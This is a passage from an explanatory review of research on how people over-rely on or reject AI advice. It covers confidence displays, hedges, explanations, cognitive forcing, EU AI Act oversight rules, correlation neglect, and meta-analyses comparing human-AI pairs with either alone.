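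When players and agents disagreed, the confidence figures were little better than chance at showing who was right. Players rarely cited confidence as their reason for a decision, and when they did, they were right only 52.3% of the time. This was partly because the agents came from different developers, so an answer given with 93% confidence by one agent wasn't necessarily more likely to be right than one given with 87% by another. The organisers had also chosen questions that exploited known weaknesses of AI, which may have made the figures less informative than they would be on ordinary questions.

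### Hedged wording

A chatbot can express doubt in words instead of numbers. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim, Vera Liao and colleagues gave people medical questions and a language model's answers, with or without such wording. First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but", made people less confident in the system and less likely to agree with it. People's own answers became more accurate, apparently because they accepted fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

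The exact phrase that opens an answer can greatly affect how often people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on answers with different openings.

| Opening words | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
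| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Every percentage is a multiple of four, which suggests about 25 judgements for each phrase. If so, the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" is only four judgements and could be due to chance. The gap between "not sure" and "certain" is far too large to be due to chance. "I would answer it's", which expresses little confidence either way, persuaded about two-thirds of people. People may therefore treat a model's answers without hedges much like answers hedged with "fairly sure".

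Hedging a correct answer makes people less likely to rely on it. If only 4% of people rely on an answer that follows "I'm not sure", nearly everyone will disregard the correct answers that a model introduces with those words. A hedge, like a confidence percentage, helps only if it matches the model's accuracy, so it needs to appear mainly where the model is likely to be wrong.

### Explanations that persuade

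Explanations are supposed to help people catch an AI's mistakes, because the reasons given for a wrong answer should make less sense. Bansal and colleagues tested this on three tasks. In two, people decided whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive or negative. In the third, they answered 20 logic questions from preparation material for a law school entrance test. An AI about as accurate as the participants helped them, and each version of each task had about 100 participants.

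Everyone who had AI help saw the AI's answer and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which for the reviews was highlighted words or phrases. On the beer reviews, people who saw only the answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 88% for those who also saw highlights supporting the AI's answer. The difference was not statistically significant, and the other two tasks also showed no significant difference.

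Although average accuracy was unchanged, explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they made people more likely to accept its answer in both cases. The AI was right about 42 of the 50 reviews. If explanations raised accuracy by one percentage point on those 42 and lowered it by five points on the other eight, overall accuracy would hardly change.

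The highlights may have had this effect because they drew attention to only one side of a review. Someone who read a highlighted sentence of praise at the beginning could easily stop there and miss the complaint at the end. When the AI's confidence was low, the researchers tried highlighting evidence for the opposite answer too. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly.

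The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people who saw highlights for its answer did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Most of these mistakes were easy to spot, and the researchers suggest that participants learned from them to rely on the AI less.

The logic questions were an especially hard test of explanations because the researchers wrote a short supporting argument for every possible answer, all in the same tone. The argument for a wrong answer was meant to sound as good as the argument for the right one. Explanations might have been more useful if they had sometimes been noticeably weaker when the AI was wrong. However, current language models can also write a fluent defence of a wrong answer.

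Users liked some of the explanations even though they did not significantly improve accuracy. On the beer reviews, 70% of people found the AI helpful when a human expert had chosen the highlights and low-confidence answers came with evidence for both sides, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. A company that judged these designs by customer satisfaction would think they were an improvement.

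### Explanations that people can check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that earlier explanations failed because checking them was too much work. In their account, people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. A simple version of this is that checking is worthwhile when

*chance that the AI is wrong × value of avoiding the mistake > cost of checking*

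Suppose an AI is wrong 20% of the time and a correct answer is worth 50 cents. If checking catches every mistake, it is worth up to 10 cents of effort. A sensible person will therefore accept an answer without checking if checking it unaided takes 15 cents of effort. If an explanation reduces that effort to 14 cents, the person still won't check, but reducing it to 5 cents makes checking worthwhile.

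Many of the explanations in earlier studies did little to reduce the effort of checking an answer. In a reading test, following a written explanation can take as much effort as reading the passage. Zhang and colleagues also tested explanations of a model's income predictions, using bars to show how much each attribute had contributed. The bars had no visible effect on when people relied on the model, though only nine people saw them. They could show that the model had given weight to marital status, but not whether its prediction was right.

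Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments in which people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people followed the AI's wrong answers about equally often with and without an explanation. In harder mazes, which took more effort to solve alone, explanations reduced over-reliance, and they helped more when they were easier to understand. People also followed fewer wrong answers when correct answers paid more, and they put a higher monetary value on explanations that saved them more effort.

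A maze suits this approach unusually well because anyone can verify a route by following it. By contrast, no explanation of a bail recommendation could let a judge verify what a defendant will do. The same calculation suggests that people will check less as AI improves. If the AI in the example were wrong only 2% of the time, checking would be worth only one cent of effort. Checking so little is reasonable for someone who suffers the consequences of her own mistakes, but a doctor's or judge's mistakes may harm other people instead.

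In a more realistic setting, Gor and colleagues found that teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an agent's explanation cited specific clues from the question. On one question, an agent agreed with the players' first answer and reported 95% confidence, while another disagreed and reported 80%. The players preferred the second agent's citation and switched to its answer, which was right.

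Quoting a clue makes an explanation easy to check, since players can compare the quotation with the question in front of them. But the researchers did not assign explanations at random, so agents that cited clues may also have been better in other ways. Players also seem to have paid attention to the wrong signs. Whether an explanation contained quotations was a good predictor of whether players chose it, but the coherence of its reasoning was a better guide to whether the answer was right. Developers who knew this could win users' trust by adding quotations without improving the answers. The researchers tested 57 features of the explanations, so about three would look significant by chance even if none mattered.

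### Making people think first

Some designs add effort for the user instead of reducing it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, borrowed the idea of cognitive forcing from medicine, where checklists and pauses are used to make doctors reconsider their first impressions. They asked 199 people to look at photographs of meals, find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and choose a similar-tasting substitute that had fewer. A simulated AI made suggestions and explained them.

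The researchers tried three ways of making people think. One group had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise their answer. A second group saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button, and a third had to wait 30 seconds for it. Two comparison groups saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately, and one of these also saw a confidence figure when the AI was uncertain.

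The forcing designs significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing the AI's suggestion immediately, but people still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the designs also made people accept fewer correct suggestions, so some of the reduction came from a general reluctance to follow the AI.

People found the designs that worked best harder to use, and they preferred and trusted them less. A hospital that chose software by staff ratings might therefore end up with the version that did least to prevent over-reliance. People who enjoy demanding mental work also benefited more than others, so forcing may be least effective for people who are least inclined to check.

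The time these designs add depends on the job. A 30-second delay adds 50 minutes to a day with 100 decisions, although people could spend some of that time thinking about the case. If the AI is meant to save work, asking people to decide first defeats much of its purpose, because they have to do the whole task unaided every time. Deciding first makes more sense for rare and serious decisions than for approving each small step of a coding agent.

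The quiz tournament also required teams to answer first, and they kept 98% of their correct first answers after seeing the agents' suggestions. But when a team's wrong answer matched one agent's and the other agent had the right one, the team failed to switch 64.5% of the time. Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but it is reasonable to give more weight to an answer that two of three sources support. Because every team answered first, the tournament can't show whether teams would have been more open to the right answer if they had seen the suggestions immediately.

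### Letting people adjust or silence the system

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, looked for a way to stop people from rejecting a good algorithm after learning that it makes mistakes. Confidence figures, hedges and forcing, by contrast, are mainly ways to stop people from accepting wrong answers. Participants forecast students' test scores and chose whether to use a statistical model's forecasts. They were considerably more likely to use the model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly, and their forecasts were more accurate as a result. The amount of adjustment allowed made little difference to how many people chose the model.

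Letting people adjust a model's forecasts slightly can't make the forecasts much worse. Suppose the model typically misses by 20 points and a person by 27. If people can move each forecast by at most 5 points, even someone who always moved it in the wrong direction would miss by about 25, which is still better than ignoring the model. Without the limit, people could replace the model's forecast with their own. But the limit also prevents someone from fully correcting a forecast that she knows to be badly wrong.

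In one part of the quiz game, agents could answer questions without consulting their team, and a wrong answer could lose points. Teams could mute an agent for the rest of the game. The researchers estimated that eight of the nine teams scored more points on average than they would have without muting. Together, the teams got 79% of the benefit that muting with perfect foresight could have brought.

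However, the teams timed their muting poorly. Only 9% of muting decisions came at the best moment, and 73% came too late, after the agent might already have lost the team points. When teams muted an agent too early, they did so by an average of almost ten questions in a 20-question game. One strong team muted its agents so readily that it lost points overall. Muting an agent for one subject instead of the whole game might have avoided some of these losses, because the agents were much better at literature than at music.

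### Practising with failures

People might rely on a system more sensibly if they saw it fail before using it. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey studied people using an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated plant. Those who had experienced rare failures of the aid during training checked its recommendations more thoroughly afterwards, though not thoroughly enough to remove the risk.

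Practice with a system does not always teach people where it will fail. All of Zhang's participants saw the model's answers and the true ones in 20 practice cases, but without a confidence figure they still trusted it about equally in easy and hard cases. The experiments on algorithm aversion found that seeing a system fail can also put people off using it, even when it performs better than they do. Trainers therefore need to show people which kinds of cases cause failures and how often failures happen, and then compare trainees' decisions when the output is right with their decisions when it is wrong.

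Users of consumer apps are more likely to get a description of a system's limits than any training. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested such descriptions with 418 people in the UK who judged an AI that looks for skin cancer. Everyone saw 15 images with the AI's cancer score, a score for the reliability of that prediction and a map of the areas that influenced it. Beforehand, one group saw no examples, while three others saw reliable predictions, unreliable predictions or one of each. A fifth group also saw that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could change the AI's prediction a lot, even though the skin was the same.

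Seeing examples changed how people rated individual predictions, compared with seeing none. It had no clear effect on their general trust in the AI once the researchers adjusted for how trusting people were at the start. Whether the examples were reliable or unreliable didn't matter. Ratings didn't become better calibrated over the 15 images, but participants had little to learn from because they never found out which predictions were right.

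Ventura and colleagues conclude that the images people saw mattered much more than the introduction. This is partly because of how they measured calibration. They compared each person's ratings with the AI's real performance on one of five sets of images, so the gap would differ between sets even if everyone gave the same ratings. If everyone rated the AI at 70%, the gap would be zero for a set where it was right on 70% of the images and 20 points for a set where it was right on 90%. For trust in individual predictions, the set of images accounted for about 31% of the variation in these gaps, but only 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves.

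Nobody in this study had to accept or reject a diagnosis, so the results show that a vivid demonstration of a system's limits can change people's opinions of its answers, but not that it would stop someone from ignoring a suspicious mole because an app gave it a low score.

### When the AI checks the expert

A design can also reverse the usual roles, so that a person advises and an AI looks for mistakes. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, asked 157 people to play a student planning a course schedule with a human adviser. In some versions the adviser overlooked an invalid course, then found the mistake by checking a rule book, asked an AI to check the schedule, or had an AI that flagged problems automatically. Every student ended up with a valid schedule.

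Students trusted the adviser less after a mistake and were less willing to return, even though the mistake had done no harm. They didn't trust the AI any more for having caught it. It made no significant difference whether the adviser had asked for the check or the AI had run automatically, although the study was too small to rule out modest effects.

Students' unchanged trust in the AI may have been reasonable, because the AI was right whether or not the adviser had made a mistake, and one correct check is weak evidence either way. Students' loss of trust in the adviser may be a bigger obstacle to using such systems. If clients see every correction, an adviser has a reason to avoid a tool that would improve her advice. An employer could have the AI check the advice before the client sees it, but the client would then know less about how reliable the adviser is. The AI in this study was never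 wrong. With a less accurate one, the adviser would have to decide which corrections to reject, and could over-rely on the AI like anyone else.

### Article 14 and awareness of automation bias

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, and some AI in products such as medical devices. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the law mentions by name.

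For systems that identify people at a distance from biometric data such as their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. Skitka found that two-person crews made as many errors as people working alone, but her crews worked together. Separate checks may lead to fewer errors if the second person doesn't know what the first decided.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

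There is little evidence that awareness of automation bias alone changes behaviour. In Skitka's study, students followed most of their aid's wrong directives despite a warning that it could be wrong, though they might have followed more without the warning. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research and concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that interrupting doctors as they make a decision improves diagnosis more than teaching them about common reasoning errors.

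Knowing what a particular system can and can't do seems to be more useful than a general warning that people tend to over-rely on machines. Wischnewski and colleagues describe a study in which people learned about an automated vehicle's abilities and limits before using it. They had fewer accidents with the less capable vehicle, although their trust in it went up. Such knowledge can help drivers recognize when to take over, but someone given only the general warning still has to work out which output is wrong.

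A provider that only added a warning about automation bias would not meet the other requirements of Article 14. But even a system with a clear manual and a working override button could have overseers who accept nearly everything. To test for this, a provider could mix outputs it knows to be wrong with ordinary ones, in a simulation or with safeguards against real harm, and count how many of the wrong ones the overseers catch. It would also need to count how many correct outputs they reject.

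## Whether a person and a machine together do better than either alone

People often put a person in charge of a machine's output, hoping the two will make fewer mistakes than the machine alone. Suppose a person working alone would be right in 80 of 100 cases and a machine in 90, and their errors are independent. Both are then right in 72 cases, only the machine in 18, only the person in 8 and neither in 2.

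The person reviews every output and can replace it with her own answer. If she overrides the machine in a share *p* of the 8 cases where only she is right, and in a share *q* of the 18 where only the machine is right, the number of correct results is

*90 + 8p − 18q*

The pair therefore beats the machine only if *q* is below 4*p*/9. A reviewer who corrects three-quarters of the errors she could correct must override fewer than a third of the right outputs she disagrees with. The pair would average 85 if she settled every disagreement by tossing a coin, and would score 80 if she always insisted on her own answer.

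The pair could score at most 98, and only if the person knew who was right in every disagreement. This limit falls if the cases that mislead the machine also tend to mislead her, as a blurred scan might. In the table, the person still scores 80 and the machine 90, and only how often they are both wrong on the same case changes.

| Both wrong | Only the person right | Only the machine right | Best possible score | *q* must be below |
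|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (independent errors) | 8 | 18 | 98 | 0.44*p* |
| 6 | 4 | 14 | 94 | 0.29*p* |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 90 | No gain possible |

A more accurate machine also leaves fewer errors for a person to correct. If the machine were right in 98 of 100 cases, the person were right in 80, and their errors were independent, only the person would be right in 1.6 cases and only the machine in 19.6. To do better than the machine alone, even a reviewer who corrected the machine in all 1.6 cases would have to override fewer than one in 12 of the correct outputs she disagreed with.

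### Counting the same evidence twice

Agreement with a machine can also mislead people when both rely on the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of sick patients and 1% of healthy ones. If only one of them assesses a patient and flags the disease, the patient has a 6.5% chance of being ill. If both flag the patient using different evidence, the chance is 83.1%.

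But if both reacted to the same shadow on the same scan, the second flag adds nothing and the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who believes it is 83% is treating overlapping evidence as independent, which is called correlation neglect. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues made this kind of mistake. Amine Bennouna, one of the researchers, compares the effect to an echo chamber, according to Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026).

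Someone who understood perfectly how the AI's advice overlapped with what she already knew would never do worse on average by seeing it, since she could ignore it whenever it added nothing. Amin and colleagues therefore describe the effect of advice as the value of its new information minus the loss from misusing it.

Much of the same team developed this idea further in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), where a worker and an AI each hold some of the clues to a yes/no question. Suppose the worker has nine equally strong clues, five for "yes" and four for "no". The AI has seen only two of her four "no" clues, so it answers "no". If the worker adds the AI's evidence to her own, she counts those two clues twice. She then has six clues for "no" against five for "yes" and changes her answer, although she has learned nothing new.

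In the model, a worker who ignores the overlap combines the evidence, measured in log odds, as follows:

*total evidence = own evidence + β × AI's evidence*

Kong and colleagues call β "trust", and a value of 1 means the person gives the AI's advice full weight. Because β describes how much a person uses the advice, it is closer to what other researchers call reliance. Kong and colleagues' formulas give the results below for a worker who is right 80% of the time when working alone, ignores the overlap completely and gives the AI full weight.

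| Share of the AI's clues the worker already has | Worker alone does best if the AI's accuracy is | The pair does best if it is | AI alone does best if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Never | Below 86% | Above 86% |
| 70% | Below 70% | 70% to 83% | Above 83% |
| 90% | Below 77% | 77% to 81% | Above 81% |

With an AI that is right 90% of the time, as in the first example, the pair would do better than either alone only if the worker had less than about 31% of the AI's clues. If they shared no clues, the pair would be right about 94% of the time. That is a more realistic target than 98%, because reaching it requires weighing the evidence well rather than knowing which of them is right.

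Someone who ignores overlap can sometimes do better by giving the AI less than full weight. This reduces the harm from double-counting, but it also wastes good advice. If the worker halved the weight, advice could make her worse only when she already had more than 75% of the AI's clues. But at an overlap of 50%, the AI alone would overtake the pair at 84% accuracy instead of 86%.

### Does double-counting explain the losses?

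Kong and colleagues applied their model to ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning. The workers first answered alone, then gave a final answer after seeing a response from GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, two language models from 2024. The analysis used 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers.

Workers' accuracy rose from 61.2% when they worked alone to 82.4% when they had help from AI. Workers who used GPT-4o reached 85.1%, but GPT-4o alone would have scored 88.4%. Workers who used Llama reached 79.5%, which was not detectably different from Llama's own 78.7%.

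Workers with GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone mainly because they gave its advice too little weight. Double-counting doesn't seem to explain the gap. The estimated overlap was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and at the weight workers gave the AI, about 0.285, advice would make them do worse only if the overlap were above about 86%. The researchers also rejected the hypothesis that workers ignored overlap completely, though they couldn't estimate precisely how well workers allowed for it.

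That low weight doesn't necessarily show distrust. The study measured the strength of the AI's evidence by how often the model got a question right in up to 50 attempts, but workers saw only one response and couldn't know whether the model would give the same answer again.

The researchers also simulated a rule that used this information to settle disagreements. It chose GPT-4o's answer in about 92% of them, compared with 70% for the real workers, and raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%, still slightly below GPT-4o alone. The simulation didn't change anyone's trust, although Infobae reports the 2.6-point gain as the result of adjusting trust. With Llama, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers, probably because they could read Llama's response and judge its reasoning.

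### What 106 experiments found

We can learn little about pairs in general from whether one pair beats its machine. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported how people did alone, how the AI did alone and how the two did together. It gives the results in Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

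| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for tasks of creating something | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
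| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but a person and an AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. This comparison slightly favors the better one, because its higher score in a given experiment is partly due to chance. That bias is unlikely to explain a gap as large as −0.54.

The result for creative tasks comes from only 34 of the 370 comparisons. It isn't clearly above zero, but it is clearly better than the result for decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that in creative tasks people can supply the idea for a picture or document while the AI fills in routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each did the whole job, and the person then chose between their answers.

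In one set of experiments, people and an AI together did better than either alone only on the task where the people were more accurate than the AI. Participants used the same kind of display, with an AI that was right 73% of the time, to spot fake hotel reviews and to identify birds. On hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own score. On birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

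If errors were independent, people sided with the right answer in about 86% of their disagreements with the AI about birds, but only 60% of those about hotels, where always siding with the AI would have been right 69% of the time. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to accept advice about it. It also means reviewers tend to add least where the machine is much better than they are.

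### Newer studies and stronger models

Most of those experiments used AI that classified or predicted. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. AI agents search for new experiments and extract the results, so the researchers can update the analysis regularly. By 26 October 2026 it included 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

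Pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is lower than the −0.23 from 2024, but the confidence intervals overlap. It also comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Without that test, a researcher can show that an AI helps its users, but not that the pair does better than the AI alone.

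Better AI therefore hasn't solved the problem, and there is reason to expect that it won't by itself. As the AI improves, people have fewer errors to correct but can still override its right answers. The analysis doesn't cover the newest models, because it includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take months to appear. The agents may also have misread some studies, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

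One difference between the two analyses concerns explanations. They had no significant effect in the 2024 analysis, but in the newer studies people gained more from AI that explained its answers. This gain was relative to working alone, so it doesn't show that explanations helped people catch the AI's errors.

### What raises trust, and what trust predicts

People who override good machines too often might do so less if they trusted the machines more. A 2011 analysis that pooled early studies of robots found that trust depended most on the robot's performance and other attributes, and moderately on the surroundings. It found little evidence that the person's characteristics mattered. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) extended this work to other automation, using 164 comparisons from 30 studies.

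People's preferences also depend on the task. MIT Sloan's *Why Our Minds Sometimes Say No* (2025) describes a meta-analysis of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. People tended to prefer AI when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise, they tended to prefer humans. Studies that measured attitudes found more enthusiasm for AI than studies that measured behaviour, so people may use a system less than their favourable opinions suggest.

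In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed studies that measured both people's trust in automation and how much they depended on it. The average correlation between the two across people was quite low. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence.

Trust can affect how much each person relies on a machine even when the correlation between trust and reliance across people is low. Suppose Anna rates a machine 6 out of 7 and Ben rates it 4, but both accept 80% of its advice. After the machine fails several times, their ratings fall to 4 and 2, and both accept only 50%. Each person's reliance falls along with their trust, even though Anna relies on the machine no more than Ben does at either time.

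Researchers therefore need to follow the same person from one decision to the next. Earlier studies had found that a general tendency to trust doesn't predict reliance on AI, so *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tests whether the trust a person reports after one problem predicts whether they will switch to the AI's answer on the next.

### Is trust worth measuring?

Some researchers think the field should pay less attention to trust. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, point out that studies of calibrated trust and of appropriate reliance largely measure the same thing. A typical experiment makes an AI more or less trustworthy and counts how often people follow it. If that count is the only measure of trust, the experiment can't show whether trust caused the reliance.

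The criticism applies to many studies but not all. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of methods, lists behaviour as one of three kinds of trust measure, alongside questionnaires and physiological signs. Studies that use only ratings have a different weakness. Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that trust ratings don't show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

Benk and Sokol also object that calibration requires a known right answer. They imagine a hiker in fog who asks an AI which path to take as a storm approaches. The AI correctly recommends the shorter path, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is hurt. How much the hiker trusted the AI matters less than whether taking the shortest path was the right goal. Waiting or turning back might have been better than either path.

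Patton and Wickens accept that trust still matters in some contexts, and there is a good case for continuing to study it. Lee and See argued in 2004 that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex for people to understand fully. A passenger can't inspect a driverless taxi's software, and a manager choosing a new program has no record of how her staff use it. In such cases people have to act on their general attitude to the system, and researchers may have no decisions to count yet.

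The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Where researchers can record each decision and later learn the right answer, they should judge reliance from those records. A trust rating is worth adding if it improves predictions of what a person will do next that already use the machine's reliability and the person's past decisions. It may also help explain a decision, for example by distinguishing a worker who believes a machine from one who fears blame for overriding it.

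### When to divide the cases

An organisation can change which cases a reviewer sees instead of trying to adjust how much she trusts a machine. Suppose an insurer receives 80 routine claims and 20 unusual ones, and can tell them apart before anyone decides them.

| | Routine claims right (of 80) | Unusual claims right (of 20) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine decides everything | 76 | 14 | 90 |
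| Person decides everything | 62 | 18 | 80 |
| Machine decides routine claims, person decides unusual ones | 76 | 18 | 94 |

The person and machine are as accurate overall as in the first example, but the person reads only 20 claims. In that first example, she could reach 94 by reviewing every output if she corrected six of the eight errors she is able to catch and wrongly overrode only two of the 18 right outputs. Few of the reviewers in the pooled experiments seem to have been that selective.

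Dividing cases between a person and a machine works only if the insurer can identify a group in which the person does better. If the machine is better at every kind of claim, letting it decide them all is best for accuracy. If the person's advantage comes from facts that turn up unpredictably, such as what a caller says on a child-welfare hotline, no rule can sort the cases beforehand, and it makes more sense to have the person review the machine's output.

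The insurer also has to decide whether the person should see the machine's answer on the unusual claims. Kong and colleagues recommend withholding the machine's advice when it is weak and mostly repeats what she knows, showing it when the two would do best together, and letting the machine decide once it would do better alone. Some existing systems pass cases to a person without sharing any of the machine's information, which Amin and colleagues describe as "learning to defer". This prevents her from double-counting the machine's evidence but also from learning anything from it.

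There is little direct evidence that dividing work is better. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. Their average effect compared with the better of the two alone was g = 0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87. In *AutoAnalysis*, pairs that divided the work did better, but those experiments may have differed in other ways. Many of them may have split each case into smaller tasks, which isn't the same as giving each whole case to either the person or the machine.

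Accuracy isn't the only reason to keep a reviewer. The calculations above count every error equally, although a missed cancer can do far more harm than a needless follow-up test. The law may also require human oversight whether or not it improves accuracy.

When nobody reviews the routine cases, a fault in the machine can go unnoticed. The insurer could reduce this risk by checking a random sample of them. If the machine decided 8,000 routine claims a year and was wrong in 5% of them, a sample of 400 would contain about 20 errors. If its error rate doubled, the sample would contain about 40, too large a rise to dismiss as chance. The people checking should decide each sampled claim before they see the machine's answer, because seeing it first might lead them to accept the errors they are supposed to find.
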